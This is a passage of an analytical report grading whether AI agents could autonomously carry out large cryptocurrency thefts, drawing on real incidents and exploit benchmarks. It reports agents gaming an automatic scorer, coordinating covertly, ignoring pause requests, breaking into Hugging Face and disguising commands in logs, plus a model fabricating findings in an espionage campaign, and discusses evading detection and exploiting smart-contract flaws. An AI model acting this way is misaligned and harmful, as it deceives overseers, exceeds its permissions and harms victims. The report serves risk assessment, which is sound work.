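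Human criminals recruited all of these people. An agent would have to find candidates, pay them, and for months keep them punctual and stop them from asking questions. The persuasion studies suggest it could manage the conversations, and it could offer to pay in cryptocurrency. But the Drift front people also had to answer technical questions face to face, without the agent's help. Two people duped into believing in the firm would have had to know something about trading already or learn it.

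### Are bodies a lasting bottleneck?

Better AI could make physical presence more valuable. As fake faces and persuasive messages become common, companies may trust remote contact less and put more weight on having met someone. The Drift theft may be an early example, since the thieves spent six months on conferences even though they had cheaper methods available. Police can also arrest and question an agent's accomplices, and an agent can't protect them as a state can.

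But only one of the nine largest thefts, Drift, involved a reported meeting, and it accounts for less than 3% of their combined losses. Investigators have described no meeting at Binance or Bybit. The Binance thieves destroyed traces, and no one has published how the Bybit thieves approached the developer at Safe, so some meetings may be unknown, but it would take several to change the pattern.

Thieves also choose their targets. If Drift's contributors would trust only people they had met, an agent could try a company whose engineers accept job interviews online. Lacking a body would limit agents much only if nearly every company with a lot of money to steal insisted on meeting in person, and in 2026 few seem to. By the same reasoning, live video is a more serious obstacle, because Binance alone accounts for nearly 60% of the nine thefts' losses and its attackers probably had to talk on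 camera. It is also the obstacle most likely to disappear, since software already produces the necessary faces, voices and quick replies, though separately.

Unlike in the earlier steps, the need for accomplices at the end doesn't depend on the target. Any thief who wants ordinary money from a very large theft has to deal with somebody who can hold it legally.

| Part of the theft | Grade | Reason |
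|---|---|---|
| Meeting a target in person | Needs a person | An agent has no body |
| Getting an unwitting person to attend for it | Not shown | Barnhart's account suggests that North Korea did this; no agent is known to have tried |
| Directing people in simple physical tasks | Done in tests, barely | Claude's shop, with workers whom others had supplied |
| Running a video call with recorded faces and typed messages | Not shown | People do it; the writing is within agents' reach |
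| Holding a live interview with a generated face and voice | Not shown | Known live uses have a person at the camera |
| Moving stolen funds quickly | Not shown | Scripts do it; no agent is known to have decided the moves |
| Turning very large sums into ordinary money | Needs a person | It takes a legal identity and somebody willing to buy |

A cheap test would be to have agents and people interview consenting engineers on live video, without the engineers knowing which interviewers were artificial. If the agents did well, that grade would change at once, and on the present trend it would be surprising if they still failed in two or three years. The last grade could change only if sellers of computing and other goods began to accept very large sums from customers they can't identify, and regulators are pushing against this.

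## Running the operation for months unnoticed

The fake trading firm kept up its story at Drift for six months, and the Binance attackers needed nearly five months. Throughout, someone had to remember what they had told each victim, coordinate several people's work, and judge when to act and when to stay quiet. An agent that did every other step well but lost track of its plan after a week would not have reached the money in either theft.

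### Working time and waiting time

A five-month theft can take much less than five months of work. The Kelp DAO thieves took the rsETH 43 days after they infected the LayerZero developer's computer, but all their recorded activity after the infection falls in the 20 days from 30 March to 18 April. One person working eight hours on each of those days would have worked 160 hours, or about one work-month (167 hours, a twelfth of a 2,000-hour working year).

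The Binance theft probably took more work. The attackers reached the wallet engineers' computers on 20 October and robbed the exchange on the 29th. TraderTraitor may have a dozen members. If all of them worked eight hours a day for those ten days, they put in 960 hours, a little under six work-months. Both totals are guesses, and neither includes writing the malware or holding the interviews. They suggest that the decisive part of a very large theft takes between one and six work-months of skilled labour.

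The attackers spent much of the rest of the operation waiting for a candidate to agree to an interview or for an exchange to make its next transfer. Waiting takes an agent little compute, but remembering is harder. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so on a long job an agent has to work from notes it wrote earlier, and any mistake in them carries over into its plan.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

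Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the first long operation in which an AI is known to have done most of the work. The attackers, who Anthropic believes were sponsored by the Chinese state, used Claude to target roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work.

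People put in a small share of the hours but made most of the decisions. They chose the targets, approved the move from finding weaknesses to exploiting them, authorised the use of stolen logins to go deeper, and decided what to take. Anthropic counts perhaps four to six of these decision points per campaign. In one example, the model worked for one to four hours, and then a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the next move.

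It isn't clear whether the model could have made those decisions alone. A spy agency might want to make them itself even if the model could. The operators also had a practical reason to check Claude's work, because it often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up. It reported obtaining logins that didn't work and presented public information as a discovery. Anthropic calls this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

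False claims would do more damage over several months than they did here, because an agent could record one in its notes and build on it for weeks with nobody checking. An agent can quickly test whether a login works, but checking whether a victim still believes its story takes longer.

Claude kept track of its work across sessions spanning several days, the longest period Anthropic describes, so the operators didn't have to reconstruct its progress each time. Anthropic also found signs that the group passed its access to other teams for the longer-term spying, so people may have run the part of the operation that required the most patience.

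Anthropic itself detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and closed the accounts over the next ten days. An agent running on its developer's servers has to avoid detection by the developer as well as the victim, while a stolen model running on other machines would only have to avoid detection by the victim.

### Four and a half days at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face without human direction. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills, and some of the agents, stuck on tasks that were often impossible, looked for ways to fool the automatic scorer. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the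 attack.

The OpenAI–Hugging Face campaign was short compared with the record thefts. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, dates the first recovered action to 02:28 UTC on 9 July and says Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July. The campaign lasted about four and a half days, including about two and a half inside Hugging Face's systems. The Binance operation lasted more than 30 times as long.

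The agents' coordination was more impressive than how long they worked. Some looked for weaknesses, others searched for credentials, and others passed on messages. One became the main organiser and, while it was active, sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Wijk and colleagues sampled the records of 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work traceable to the organiser. It had arrived about ten hours after the board began, and the agent that started the board had given it a dossier of the research so far. Agents can therefore pass a plan to one another through written notes, as they would need to in any operation lasting months.

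The agents also duplicated each other's work, got in each other's way and ignored requests to pause. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they didn't always distrust goals from other agents. One agent had doubts about running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, and another then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline.

The agents' worst mistake was believing that the scorer would check how they had found their answers, which OpenAI's version didn't do. Most of them had already got the right answer by cheating, so hundreds of agents spent days attacking a company to solve a problem that didn't exist. A human team can also act on a false assumption, but this kind of error ruins long operations, and talking to each other didn't prevent it.

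### Coming back after a setback

The Binance attackers came back about three months after the company caught them in June, with a different method and target. OpenAI's agents also recovered from a setback, though a much milder one. Agents in earlier training runs had been leaving each other messages on a message board since 12 May. By 4 July their activity had caused an outage, and OpenAI's security team closed one of their routes, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, which wiped the board. By 8 July agents in the restarted tests had built a new one.

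The wipe had destroyed the old notes, so the later agents apparently had to work out how to communicate again. That makes the recovery more impressive technically, but it took no patience. The agents returned to the same service within days, while the Binance attackers waited and changed their approach. OpenAI's staff didn't yet understand what they had interrupted, so they weren't watching for it to return. No published account describes an agent that noticed it had been caught, kept quiet for weeks and then tried something else.

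### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion when a system that uses language models to sort security alerts connected several warning signs, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The agents had entered the company's production systems on a Saturday and lost access on the Monday. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

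An internal OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff decided that the test didn't need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Another alert on 19 July led to a proper investigation. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack the next day, four days after Hugging Face had made it public.

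That alert came 68 days after the first message on 12 May, a longer span than the whole Kelp DAO operation. Semafor's *OpenAI hack shows emergent AI risks* (2026) describes successive generations of agents operating undetected for weeks. The agents were conspicuous enough to crash a service, but people who saw the signs misjudged them. An agent can evidently last for weeks if the defenders are slow. Two of the three organisations that Claude models broke into by accident hadn't noticed, which also suggests this.

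The agents researched how to alter the logs of their own actions, and in roughly 7% of the records that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, an agent had succeeded in disguising a command. All the cases they saw were small. The agents were trying to fool a scorer they imagined, and hiding from a security team would take other skills, but falsifying a log is useful for both.

The agents took 17,613 recorded actions during the intrusion, or between two and three a minute for four and a half days, and Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reports that most of them failed. Agents make up for poor judgement by trying thousands of things, which makes them easier to notice because each failure can leave a trace. To stay hidden for months, an agent would have to act more slowly and choose its actions better, and nobody has measured whether agents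 can do this.

### What a time horizon measures

METR's time horizon is the most widely cited measure of how long a task an agent can handle. It is the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by the time a skilled person would need rather than the time the agent runs. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that METR times people on a set of mostly software tasks, has each model attempt every task about eight times, and fits a curve relating the chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve predicts success half the time.

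The 80% horizon comes from the same curve and is always shorter. If the odds of success halve each time a task doubles in length, an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have an 80% horizon of 4 hours.

| Length of task | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 16 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 64 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| 256 hours | 1 to 16 | 6% |
| 1,024 hours | 1 to 64 | 1.5% |

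The 80% horizon here is four hours, which is closer to the relevant number than 16 hours for a step that allows only one attempt, such as deceiving Bybit's signers. For a thief who can try many companies, the bottom row may matter more, because its 1.5% success rate is close to the one in 58 that Binance's count implies. If the curve held that far, an agent with a 16-hour horizon could already complete a six-work-month job about as often as human thieves succeed at Binance. But nobody has tested the curve at such lengths, and in METR's tasks and AISI's cyber ranges, nobody is trying to stop the agent.

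### Sixteen hours, with warnings

METR evaluated Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026, and its running tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gives the model a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with that set of tasks, so the true figure could be much higher.

METR also warned in March 2026 that its results were becoming more sensitive to choices in the analysis as models reached the top of the test. It reported that correcting one modelling mistake had cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. An error of that size would move the projections below by only a month or two.

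Cheating is a bigger problem. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested the same way, and its estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how it scored those attempts. METR counts exploiting a flaw in the test as a failure, but that skill would be useful to a thief.

In its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that models remain weaker at judgement than at coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one exercise, models designed new tests for AI, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful.

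A long theft needs both technical skill and judgement. Much of the technical work is easy to check, but deciding which engineer to approach, or whether a victim has become suspicious, takes judgement.

### Agents in ordinary work

OpenAI's data on its own staff's use of agents gives much lower figures. In September 2026 OpenAI said that over half of its agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed human intervention. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that by November agents were completing 35% of coding tasks of that length unaided, up from 13% in March, and 46% of tasks of two to four hours, up from 23%.

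In March the odds of success roughly halved between the shorter tasks and the longer ones (see the table above). A METR-style curve fitted to these figures gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in the autumn, or one doubling every five months. The 80% horizon hardly changes, going from about 13 minutes to about 16. Only the rough pattern is useful, because two points are very few for fitting a curve and the 80% values lie far outside the task lengths that OpenAI reported.

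Naam finds the same pattern in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues that real work is messier than benchmarks, and that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than popular forecasts predict. If he is right, agents are becoming more able to finish long jobs some of the time, but not much more dependable on short ones.

OpenAI's figures may understate what agents could do in a theft. Staff may have handed over harder tasks as the models improved, and code for a company's main systems has to meet standards that a thief's script doesn't. Agents' success rate also varied by type of work, at 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing code for running models.

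### How long until a work-month

The number of doublings an agent needs is log₂(target ÷ current horizon). From a 16-hour horizon, reaching one work-month (167 hours) takes log₂(167 ÷ 16), or 3.4 doublings, and reaching six work-months (about 1,000 hours) takes 6. METR first estimated that horizons double every seven months. For more recent models the doubling time is closer to four months, and *METR Time Horizons*, a post subtitled "Now 10x/Year", puts it at about 3.5. The last row of the table starts from the rough estimate for OpenAI's own work.

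| Starting point | Doubling time | One work-month | Six work-months |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, 16 hours in March 2026 | 4 months | after 14 months, May 2027 | after 24 months, March 2028 |
| METR, 16 hours in March 2026 | 7 months | after 24 months, March 2028 | after 42 months, September 2029 |
| OpenAI's staff, about 2 hours in October 2026 | 5 months | after 31 months, May 2029 | after 44 months, June 2030 |

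These dates could be too early. They assume that skill at software carries over to deceiving people and staying unnoticed, and that nobody interferes. They also mark when an agent would succeed at a single job half the time, but a theft needs several jobs to succeed in a row.

They could also be too late. An attacker may accept a success rate far below 50%, and a theft divides into smaller jobs whose results an agent can often check before going on. METR measures one agent at a time, but at Hugging Face hundreds of agents pooled their work and reached milestones that Wijk and colleagues think none could have reached alone. Some took risks with their own tasks to gain information for the rest. Agents working in parallel would still have to wait for an engineer's reply, but they could get through the 960 hours of work at Binance in much less than ten days.

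The doubling time may also shrink if AI speeds up its own development. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026. They estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. But Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence METR found most useful, and the index behind the estimate covers tasks that are easy to check.

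In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi writes that a naive extrapolation from this puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without people, less than a year away, though he allows that the estimates could be wrong or a bottleneck could appear. Naam thinks the forecasts behind such claims have moved further from the evidence each month. If horizons were already doubling every two months, agents would have reached a horizon of one work-month by about October 2026, and OpenAI's figures for that autumn make this hard to believe.

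### The grade

| Part of the step | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping an attack going for several days | Done in the world | Nobody directed the agents at Hugging Face |
| Coordinating many lines of work | Done in the world | Hundreds of agents shared out tasks there, untidily |
| Resuming after defenders step in | Done in the world, barely | Agents rebuilt their message board, but OpenAI's staff didn't know what they had interrupted |
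| Following one plan for months while alert defenders look for it | Not shown | No published case or test |

A theft like Binance's depends on the last row, so the whole step is graded "not shown". Agents could plausibly start to manage the amount of work involved between spring 2027 and mid-2030. The early date requires METR's faster trend to carry over to messy work, and the late date assumes that OpenAI's figures are the better guide, so 2028 or 2029 looks more likely than either.

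There is no comparable trend for staying hidden. A useful test would put agents on a company-sized network for several weeks, with a security team that knew an intruder might be there, and record how long each agent went undetected and what it did after being caught. Until someone runs such a test, the evidence will come from real incidents, which are biased towards agents that were noticed.

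## Thefts that exploit code and deceive nobody

A smart contract holds its money in public, under rules that anybody can read. An outsider who finds a mistake in those rules may be able to take the money in one transaction, without the months of hiding needed to steal from inside a company. North Korea's hackers have stolen only about 1% of their total this way. The method suits an AI agent better than infiltrating a company does, because it doesn't require interviews or tricking the people who sign transactions.

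### How a rounding error becomes a withdrawal

Balancer is a platform where people trade tokens with pools of money held by smart contracts. In November 2025, an attacker took more than $120 million from it by exploiting the direction in which a contract rounded its calculations, according to Xiao, Killian and colleagues.

Contracts on Ethereum calculate in whole numbers, so a contract that calculates a price of 1.9 units has to charge either 1 or 2. It should always round in the pool's favour. If it charges 1, the customer gains 0.9 of a unit, which is normally worthless, because a unit of ether is a billionth of a billionth of one coin. But an attacker may be able to trade until the pool holds only a handful of units of some token. An error of one unit in a balance of ten is 10%. If the contract sets its prices from that balance, the prices are now wrong too, and the attacker can keep trading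 at them. In this simplified account, repeated trades can turn a tiny error into a large loss. The network processes these trades correctly, because the contract's own rules allow each one.

The attacker can also rehearse, because anyone can copy a public blockchain as it stood at a given moment and run transactions on the copy. An agent can fail many times in private and send only the version that works. The Bybit thieves couldn't rehearse deceiving the signers in this way. A transaction on the live network either completes in full or has no effect, so a failure usually costs only a small fee. An attacker who needs a large sum to distort a price can take out a flash loan, which requires no collateral because the borrower has to repay it within the same transaction.

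### LuBian's weak keys

The largest loss that needed no deception may have been at LuBian, a Chinese bitcoin mining pool whose members combined their computing power and shared the coins they earned. In December 2020, somebody moved about 127,000 bitcoin, then worth about $3.5 billion, out of its wallets. The loss became public only in August 2025, when the tracing company Arkham published an analysis. If an outsider took the coins, this was the second-largest cryptocurrency theft on record, after the one at Binance.

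Arkham thinks LuBian generated its private keys in a way that let an attacker guess them. LuBian's software reportedly derived its keys from a 32-bit random number, which has only about 4.3 billion possible values, compared with the usual 10⁷⁷ or so. A machine that checked 100,000 values a second could try them all in about 12 hours.

Much of the rest is disputed. In October 2025 US prosecutors announced that they had about 127,000 bitcoin in custody and were seeking to confiscate it from Chen Zhi, the head of a Cambodian conglomerate, whom they accuse of running scam compounds. They didn't explain how they had obtained the keys. The following month a Chinese state cybersecurity agency suggested that American government hackers had carried out the 2020 theft. An insider could also have moved the coins, possibly without exploiting the weak keys.

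Guessing weak keys takes computing power and hardly any judgement. An agent could do it, but so could anyone with an ordinary program. Researchers publicised this type of weakness in 2023, so few wallets with the same fault are likely to still hold much money.

### Two tests from 2025

Researchers have tested agents on code exploits more thoroughly than on any other part of a theft, because they can run an exploit on a copy of the blockchain and measure exactly how much it would have stolen. In *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation*, Gervais and Zhou (2025) describe A1, a system they built at University College London and the University of Sydney. A1 gives a language model the address of a contract that thieves robbed, tools for reading the contract's code, and a copy of the blockchain from the time of the theft. The model writes an exploit, gets the results of running it, and tries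 again, up to five times.

In tests of the AI agent A1, each of six models tried twice to reproduce each of 36 past thefts. At least one attempt succeeded for 26 of the 36. On the 27 cases from an existing benchmark, A1 succeeded on 63%, compared with 37% for ItyFuzz, a conventional tool that tests a contract with large numbers of automatically generated inputs.

Of the $9.33 million A1 took in simulation, $8.59 million came from one contract, and the other 25 averaged about $30,000. Any profit counts as a success in A1's results. It took about $10,300 from SafeMoon, a token whose real attacker made $8.6 million, according to *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026).

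Xiao and colleagues built a larger test, SCONE-bench, in a project run by Anthropic and MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. It contains 405 contracts that thieves exploited between 2020 and 2025. The agent starts with a million coins and has an hour to gain at least 0.1 of a coin. Ten models, with eight tries at each contract, together exploited 207 of the 405 and took $550 million in the test.

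Most of those thefts were public knowledge before the models were trained, so the models may have remembered how the thefts worked. The results are more useful for contracts that thieves exploited after the models' training data ended. Three models together exploited 19 of 34 such contracts, worth up to $4.6 million, and two contracts accounted for 92% of that value. A year earlier, the best models had exploited 2% of such contracts, worth about $5,000.

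Xiao and colleagues conclude that agents could have carried out more than half of the blockchain exploits of 2025. They had excluded thefts that relied on deception or stolen private keys, such as the Bybit theft, and they told the agent which contract to attack. The 19 exploits behind their conclusion were worth about a third of one percent of what Bybit lost.

The newer tests below have superseded these scores, but the economics still hold. Gervais and Zhou assume that one contract in 1,000 has a flaw like those in their benchmark. Scanning 1,000 contracts with their most expensive model costs about $3,590, so an agent that succeeds with 63% of the flaws spends about $5,700 for each one it exploits. This is close to their estimate that an attacker breaks even when a flaw is worth $6,000. A defender needs $60,000, which would be consistent with owners paying whoever reports a flaw about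 a tenth of the money at risk.

### Flaws that nobody knew about

Xiao and colleagues also tried contracts with no known flaw, which is much closer to what a thief would face. They started with 9.4 million contracts added to one blockchain in six months and kept the 2,849 that were traded tokens with published code and at least $1,000 available to trade. Two models, working on a copy of the blockchain, each found two usable flaws, worth $3,694 in total.

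Scanning with the cheaper model, GPT-5, cost $3,476, so a thief would have made a profit of only $218. The models found two flaws in 2,849 contracts, though they may have missed others. That rate of 0.07% is close to the one in 1,000 that Gervais and Zhou assumed.

Four days after an agent found one of the two flaws, a real attacker exploited it and took about $1,000. An anonymous volunteer rescued the money that the other flaw put at risk.

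### Whether agents can profit from what they find

An agent that has found a flaw must still use it to steal money, and researchers disagree about how hard that is. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) presents a benchmark of 117 serious flaws, mostly from competitions in which auditors win prizes for finding flaws in code. The best model, GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 71.0% on stealing the money, compared with 33.3% for GPT-5 about six months earlier. Agents were worse at finding flaws than at exploiting them. The security firm OpenZeppelin (2026) reviewed the benchmark and reported that at least four flaws labelled as serious can't be exploited in practice.

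*Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) reached the opposite conclusion, that exploiting a flaw is harder than spotting it. It used 22 real thefts from after mid-February 2026, when the models it tested were already on sale. The best agent spotted 13 of the 20 flaws it could be graded on. But when five agents each tried to exploit all 22, with six hours per attempt, none of the 110 attempts made a profit. Agents gave up after failed transactions or couldn't put the steps of an attack together.

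Two engineers at the venture capital firm a16z got a similar result in April 2026. Bloomberg reports that their AI always found the flaw but couldn't fully design a profitable exploit.

Zhou is affiliated with BlockSec, a blockchain security company, which has an interest in the conclusion that clients still need human auditors. Zero successes in 110 attempts is still striking, but it is weaker evidence than 110 separate cases would be, because the five agents faced the same 22 thefts. If each theft counts as one trial, a true success rate of up to about 13% could plausibly produce no successes.

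By contrast, the newest of these studies, *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), used an updated SCONE-bench to test models on 12 contracts that thieves had exploited since 1 January 2026. Claude Mythos Preview exploited all 12 and took $35 million, about 75% more than the next model.

| | Peng and colleagues | Cheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts | 22, exploited after mid-February 2026 | 12, exploited after 1 January 2026 |
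| Strongest model | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
| Tries per contract | One | Eight |
| Money to start with | The agent had to obtain the tokens it needed | A million coins, in the original version of the test |
| Result | No profit in 110 attempts | All 12 exploited |

A better model can't explain the whole gap. Claude Opus 4.5, which is older than Opus 4.6, had already exploited 13 of 20 recent contracts on the original SCONE-bench, so that test was easier than Peng's. An agent with a million ether, worth billions of dollars, doesn't have to arrange a loan, which was one of the things Peng's agents failed to do. Real attackers can borrow the money, but they have to build the loan into the attack. Running Mythos Preview on the 22 thefts where the earlier models failed would show how much of the gap comes from the model, but nobody has done this.

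Huang and colleagues tested AI agents separately on finding and on exploiting the flaws behind 541 real thefts. In June 2026 the best agent, which used GPT-5.5, identified 37.5% of the flaws. When told where the flaw was, it captured on average 43.7% of what the real thief had made. Multiplying the two figures suggests that an agent that had to do both would capture about 16% of the thief's takings. That is probably too low, because flaws that are easy to find may also be easy to exploit, and the test accepts only an exact label for the flaw.

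The agents also did better on thefts they might have read about. Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.3% of the flaws in older thefts and 20.9% of those in thefts from 2025 onwards. When told where the flaws were, it exploited 44.9% of the older ones and 38.8% of the newer ones, a smaller drop.

Price and access matter more to a runaway agent than a small difference in skill. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 36.6% at exploiting flaws and cost $0.37 a case, while Opus 4.7 scored 42.3% and cost $4.45. DeepSeek lets anyone download its models, so no developer could cut off an agent that runs on a downloaded copy.

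### The small thefts of 2026

By mid-June, the second quarter of 2026 had already seen about 70 thefts, twice as many as any earlier quarter, and $746 million in losses, according to The Defiant (2026), which uses figures from the public database DefiLlama. The Drift and Kelp DAO thefts accounted for about $577 million of the losses. The other 68 thefts took about $169 million, the same total as the 34 thefts of the first quarter, so their average was half as large, at about $2.5 million.

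The counts are rough. TRM Labs found 207 hacks in the first half of the year, about twice as many as DefiLlama's figures for the two quarters, so the two must define a hack differently. Both also include hacks that did not exploit flaws in code. But hacks are clearly increasing. The Block's *Crypto hacks hit record high in H1 2026* (2026) reports that the security firm Blockaid found more exploits in six months than in all of 2025.

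Many researchers think AI explains the rise. Some of those Bloomberg interviewed see its suddenness as a sign of AI, and one said attackers can now find weaknesses in days or hours that once took months. DL News' *Crypto hackers armed with AI stand to make millions of dollars* quotes Stephen Ajayi of the security firm Hacken, who sees identical attacks on many contracts at once and thousands of contracts probed within minutes. An ordinary script can do both, so these patterns are evidence of automation but not of a model making decisions.

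Old code is a slightly better clue that a thief used AI. Truebit lost $26 million through a pricing error in a contract more than five years old. AI makes it easier to search forgotten contracts, which would explain why the flaw survived for years before someone exploited it. But someone might also have found it by hand, and nobody has confirmed that the thief used AI.

A third clue comes from contracts whose owners never published their source code. Anyone can see the compiled code that computers run, but AI models read it faster than people do. Chainalysis counted at least $36.7 million stolen from such contracts in six months and links the rise in these thefts to AI, according to BeInCrypto's *AI Pipelines Give Attackers Structural Advantage Over Crypto Defenders, Chainalysis Says*. This is the most convincing of the three clues because it shows a change in which contracts thieves can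 profitably attack, not only in how many. But the link to AI is inferred from the victims' side, and the firms drawing it sell protection against such attacks.

As with the larger thefts of 2026, only the attackers' own records could settle the matter, like those NorForge found for the website break-ins.

### Why large contracts are harder

An agent that can rob many small contracts may not be able to rob a large one. OpenAI cautions that widely used contracts get far more scrutiny than the code in its benchmark and may be harder to exploit. The results so far are consistent with that. The most an agent has taken from unfamiliar contracts in these tests is $35 million, from 12 contracts. That is about 1/180 of the Binance loss, and thieves had already exploited flaws in those 12 contracts. In contracts with no known flaws, agents found exploits worth $3,694.

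The difference in costs between attackers and defenders also matters much less for large contracts. When $10,000 is at stake, only the attacker can afford to search for flaws, but when $100 million is at stake, both can afford to search every day, and the owner can start before the contract goes live. In Gervais and Zhou's simulations, someone who looked for a flaw immediately had an 86–89% chance of finding it before the historical attacker struck, but a week's delay cut the chance to 6–21%.

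An owner who finds a flaw can't always fix it, though. Of the 541 contracts that Huang and colleagues studied, only 153 had a way to replace the code. The owners of the rest would have had to use an emergency stop, if there was one, or persuade users to move their money. Agents are also poor at repairs, and even the best blocked the attack without breaking the contract for ordinary users less than a quarter of the time.

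To limit the damage from undiscovered flaws, some platforms also use circuit breakers, which pause or cap withdrawals above a set amount. Bloomberg reports that the trading venue Jupiter has one.

### The rare large flaw

Thieves exploited Balancer's code even though several firms had audited it and it had been public for years. Poly Network lost about $610 million to a flaw in its contracts.

In SCONE-bench, Xiao and colleagues compared the size of 48 thefts with the length and complexity of the code and found almost no relationship. The amount stolen depended on how much money the contract held, so a flaw in a contract that holds a lot of money is not necessarily harder to exploit than one in a contract that holds little. But the sample includes only contracts that somebody robbed. People may have found and fixed the easy flaws in rich contracts early, in which case the remaining flaws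 would be hard to find.

DL News reports that Octane Security's AI tool found a serious flaw in Nethermind, one of the programs that run the Ethereum network. An attacker with an equally good tool might have found it first.

The published thefts also suggest that an agent might need many successes before a very large one. The median theft in Huang and colleagues' set made $49,000, and the largest made $513 million, nearly half the total for all 541. If an agent's successes had the same spread, it would need about 375 of them for an even chance of one as large as the biggest. That is more than the 325 thefts of every kind that TRM counted in a year. The estimate would be too high if agents looked only at rich contracts, and too low if those contracts are better defended.

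Cheng and colleagues report that the money their models can take on the test has doubled every 0.7 months since Opus 4.5. The total can't exceed what the 12 contracts held, and Mythos Preview has already exploited all of them, so it means little that the same rate would turn $35 million into Binance's $6.3 billion in a little over five months. Much of the money may also have come from one contract, Truebit, which lost $26 million in the real theft. The result is better evidence that agents can now assemble a complete attack, which they failed to do in Peng's test, but it doesn't do much to show whether they can find a flaw that years of auditing missed.

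### The grade

| Part of the route | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a contract that somebody else has chosen | Done in tests | Mythos Preview succeeded with 12 of 12 recent cases, with up to eight tries each |
| Finding an unknown flaw in a contract in use and making a profit from it | Done in tests, barely | Two flaws in 2,849 contracts, worth $3,694 on a copied blockchain |
| Robbing a live contract | Not shown | Researchers suspect it, but nobody has published the attackers' records |
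| Taking hundreds of millions from a widely used contract | Not shown | Agents have only repeated thefts that people had already carried out, or found tiny ones |

The route as a whole is therefore "done in tests". The third grade could change soon, because an agent with a working exploit on a copied blockchain needs only a funded address to try it on the live one. Unlike the tests, a live attempt would face competitors, who can copy a profitable transaction while it waits in the network's queue. An agent may already have robbed a small contract unaided without anyone knowing, since a theft of $49,000 rarely gets a full investigation.
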